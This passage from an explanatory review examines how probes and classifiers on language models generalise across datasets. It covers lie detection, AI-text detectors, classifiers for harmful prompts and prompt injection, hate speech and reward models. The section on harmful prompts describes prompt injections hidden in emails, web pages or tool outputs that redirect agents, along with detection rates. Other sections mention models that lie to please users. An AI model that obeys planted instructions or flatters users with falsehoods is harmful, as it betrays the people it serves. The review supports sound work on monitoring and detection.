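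The evidence on whether pooling training datasets helps seems contradictory. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on a seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on other datasets. Training on three datasets raised the AUC on a held-out one by 23 to 42 points for three of the models.

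Both results can be right, because pooling can be far better than training on a single poor source and still be worse than training on the target. The number of datasets may also matter. Ying and colleagues cite Liu, Chen, Cheng and He (2024), who found robust transfer after training on more than 40 datasets. Ying and colleagues' pooled probe did well on both kinds of lie, but its training data included examples of both, so that result wasn't a test on a new dataset.

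### Detectors of AI-written text

Whether a person or a machine wrote a text is a fact, so labelling rules hardly differ between datasets. The input texts do differ, because new models write differently and each genre has its own style. The probability of a label given a text can also change. If newer models write more like people, a passage that once was probably written by a person could now be the work of a person or a machine.

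Researchers can separate these causes more easily with text than with speech, because they can have a new model answer the same prompts. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained detectors on ChatGPT's answers and tested them on text from five open models with up to 13 billion parameters. On the same collection of questions, one detector's AUC was between 0.976 and 0.993 for all five. On a different collection, another detector's AUC was between 0.499 and 0.607, whichever model had written the text. The genre seems to matter more than which model wrote the text, but these figures come from two different detectors. The pattern is similar for hallucination probes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), a probe's AUC typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when it was used on another model's text.

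In *OpenTuringBench* (2025), most detectors had a precision near 1 on texts from new generators but an F1 of only about 0.6, so they missed many of the machine-written texts. A misplaced cut-off could explain the difference from the near-perfect scores above, since it would lower F1 but not AUC. On essays, a genre missing from the training data, the best F1 was 0.51.

A detector that uses written reasoning may transfer better. *READER* (2026) tested one on text from models absent from its training data, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The detector beat the others by 5 to 35 points of average accuracy, though that result alone doesn't show that the reasoning caused the improvement.

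The closest evidence on pooling comes from Tripathi, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Gating Ensemble Networks for AI-Generated Text Detection*. They trained a separate detector for each genre and used a domain classifier to set each detector's weight. Their method relies on the kind of classifier that domain-adversarial training tries to defeat. On new genres, the ensemble outperformed models twice its size, so data from several genres can help without requiring one network to treat them all alike.

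### Harmful prompts and hate speech

Companies also use classifiers to block harmful requests, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts and trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The AUC was 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and test data, but 0.912 when Fomin left the test dataset out of training. With three other language models, the gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

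Most of these datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. Polak and colleagues' formula gives an AUC of 0.97 from each dataset's share of malicious prompts alone. A probe identified the dataset from the activations with 89% accuracy, so recognizing the dataset could account for much of the 0.996. The 0.912 is also an imperfect measure, because it combines scores from separately trained classifiers whose scales may differ.

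On five datasets that contain both classes, accuracy was also lower when the tested dataset was left out of training, by 12.5 points on average. These datasets differ in their inputs and in what counts as "malicious", which can be a request for weapons, an attempt to extract a password or a hidden instruction.

Standard remedies barely helped. Domain-adversarial training raised average accuracy by 0.4 points, but its results were unstable, and reweighting the datasets lowered accuracy by up to 1.0 point. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered it by 1.75 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.02, so the 16 directions also carried useful information about harm. All the tests on left-out datasets used pooled training, but Fomin didn't compare it with training on a single dataset, so the benefit of pooling is unknown.

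Prompting a language model to judge the requests avoids training on these datasets. Llama-3.1-8B caught 86% of directly harmful requests and falsely flagged 4.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 70% and 6.8% for the probe. But it caught only 7% of the hidden instructions, compared with 67% for the probe. On a smaller test of hidden instructions, rewording the judge's prompt raised its detection rate from 11% to 93%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 1.4% to 18.9%.

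Hate speech is closer to emotion, because people disagree about what counts. *xList-Hate* (2026) describes how definitions vary between laws, institutions and researchers, and how those differences carry over into datasets. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) pooled sixteen datasets by merging hate, offensive language and abuse into one class, much as emotion researchers merge excitement into happiness. Different labelling schemes don't always prevent transfer, though. In *PersonaHate* (2026), the best models trained on synthetic posts had an F1 above 70% on three of four benchmarks with different schemes.

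### Reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one. If it gives the two answers scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is σ(r₁ − r₂). Random guessing picks the preferred answer half the time.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent, on three datasets about helpfulness:

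| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 kept 86% of the achievable improvement over guessing on UltraFeedback, but only 49% on Anthropic Helpful. Across the two language model families Le and colleagues tested, training on a different helpfulness dataset lowered scores by an average of 8.4 points.

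On three datasets about harmlessness, accuracy fell by an average of only 2.0 points when models were tested on a dataset they had not been trained on. The average is this small partly because models trained on the other two datasets were more accurate on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Llama, for example, scored 89.3% on that test set after training on PKU-SafeRLHF and 96.5% after training on RAIL. On other pairs of datasets, accuracy fell by up to 10 points.

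The inputs and the meaning of the labels both differ between these datasets. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. In the Anthropic data, people chose between two answers. In HelpSteer3, several annotators gave graded preferences, and in UltraFeedback, the preferences come from GPT-4. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

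Training on pooled datasets appears to help reward models do well on more kinds of test. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a model trained on 100,000 human votes scored 69.4 at predicting human votes but averaged 61.7 over seven benchmarks. A model trained on a mixture of datasets scored 63.1 on the votes and averaged 69.4 on the benchmarks. The datasets also differ in size and quality, so variety may not explain the whole difference. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) also got its best average from a mixture of counselling and general data, but one of its two tests came from the counselling dataset used in training.

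### What carries over from speech

Several of these failures were predictable from the speech results alone. In both fields, pooling datasets with unequal label proportions created a shortcut, adversarial training gave small or unstable gains, and a high score on familiar data was a poor predictor of the score on a new dataset.

The size of the loss in speech emotion recognition doesn't predict the size of the loss for classifiers built on language models. RAVDESS has 24 actors, while Bhandari and colleagues had at least 643,000 training examples for each language model. Listeners often disagree about an emotion, but a trivia answer can usually be checked and a text has a definite author. Even among language-model classifiers, the loss ranged from almost nothing to all performance above chance. The speech results on conflicting labels are most relevant to hate speech and preferences, where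 the labels also depend on judgement.

The test methods are easier to transfer. A developer can run the equivalent of a leave-one-corpus-out test and compare the result with that of a model trained on the left-out dataset. A baseline that predicts from the dataset or task alone, like the one on RAGTruth, shows how much of a pooled score a shortcut could explain.

Probes on language models also need to be tested again whenever the model changes, because their input changes with it. When Fomin left a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools out of the training data, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of them and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Further training of the same model can also affect a probe's accuracy. Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary falsehoods had an AUC of 0.74 for detecting lies told to please the user in the base version of Llama 70B,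 but 0.62 in the chat version. If the telephone company updates its chatbot's language model, it will have to retrain the probe and repeat the tests on left-out datasets.
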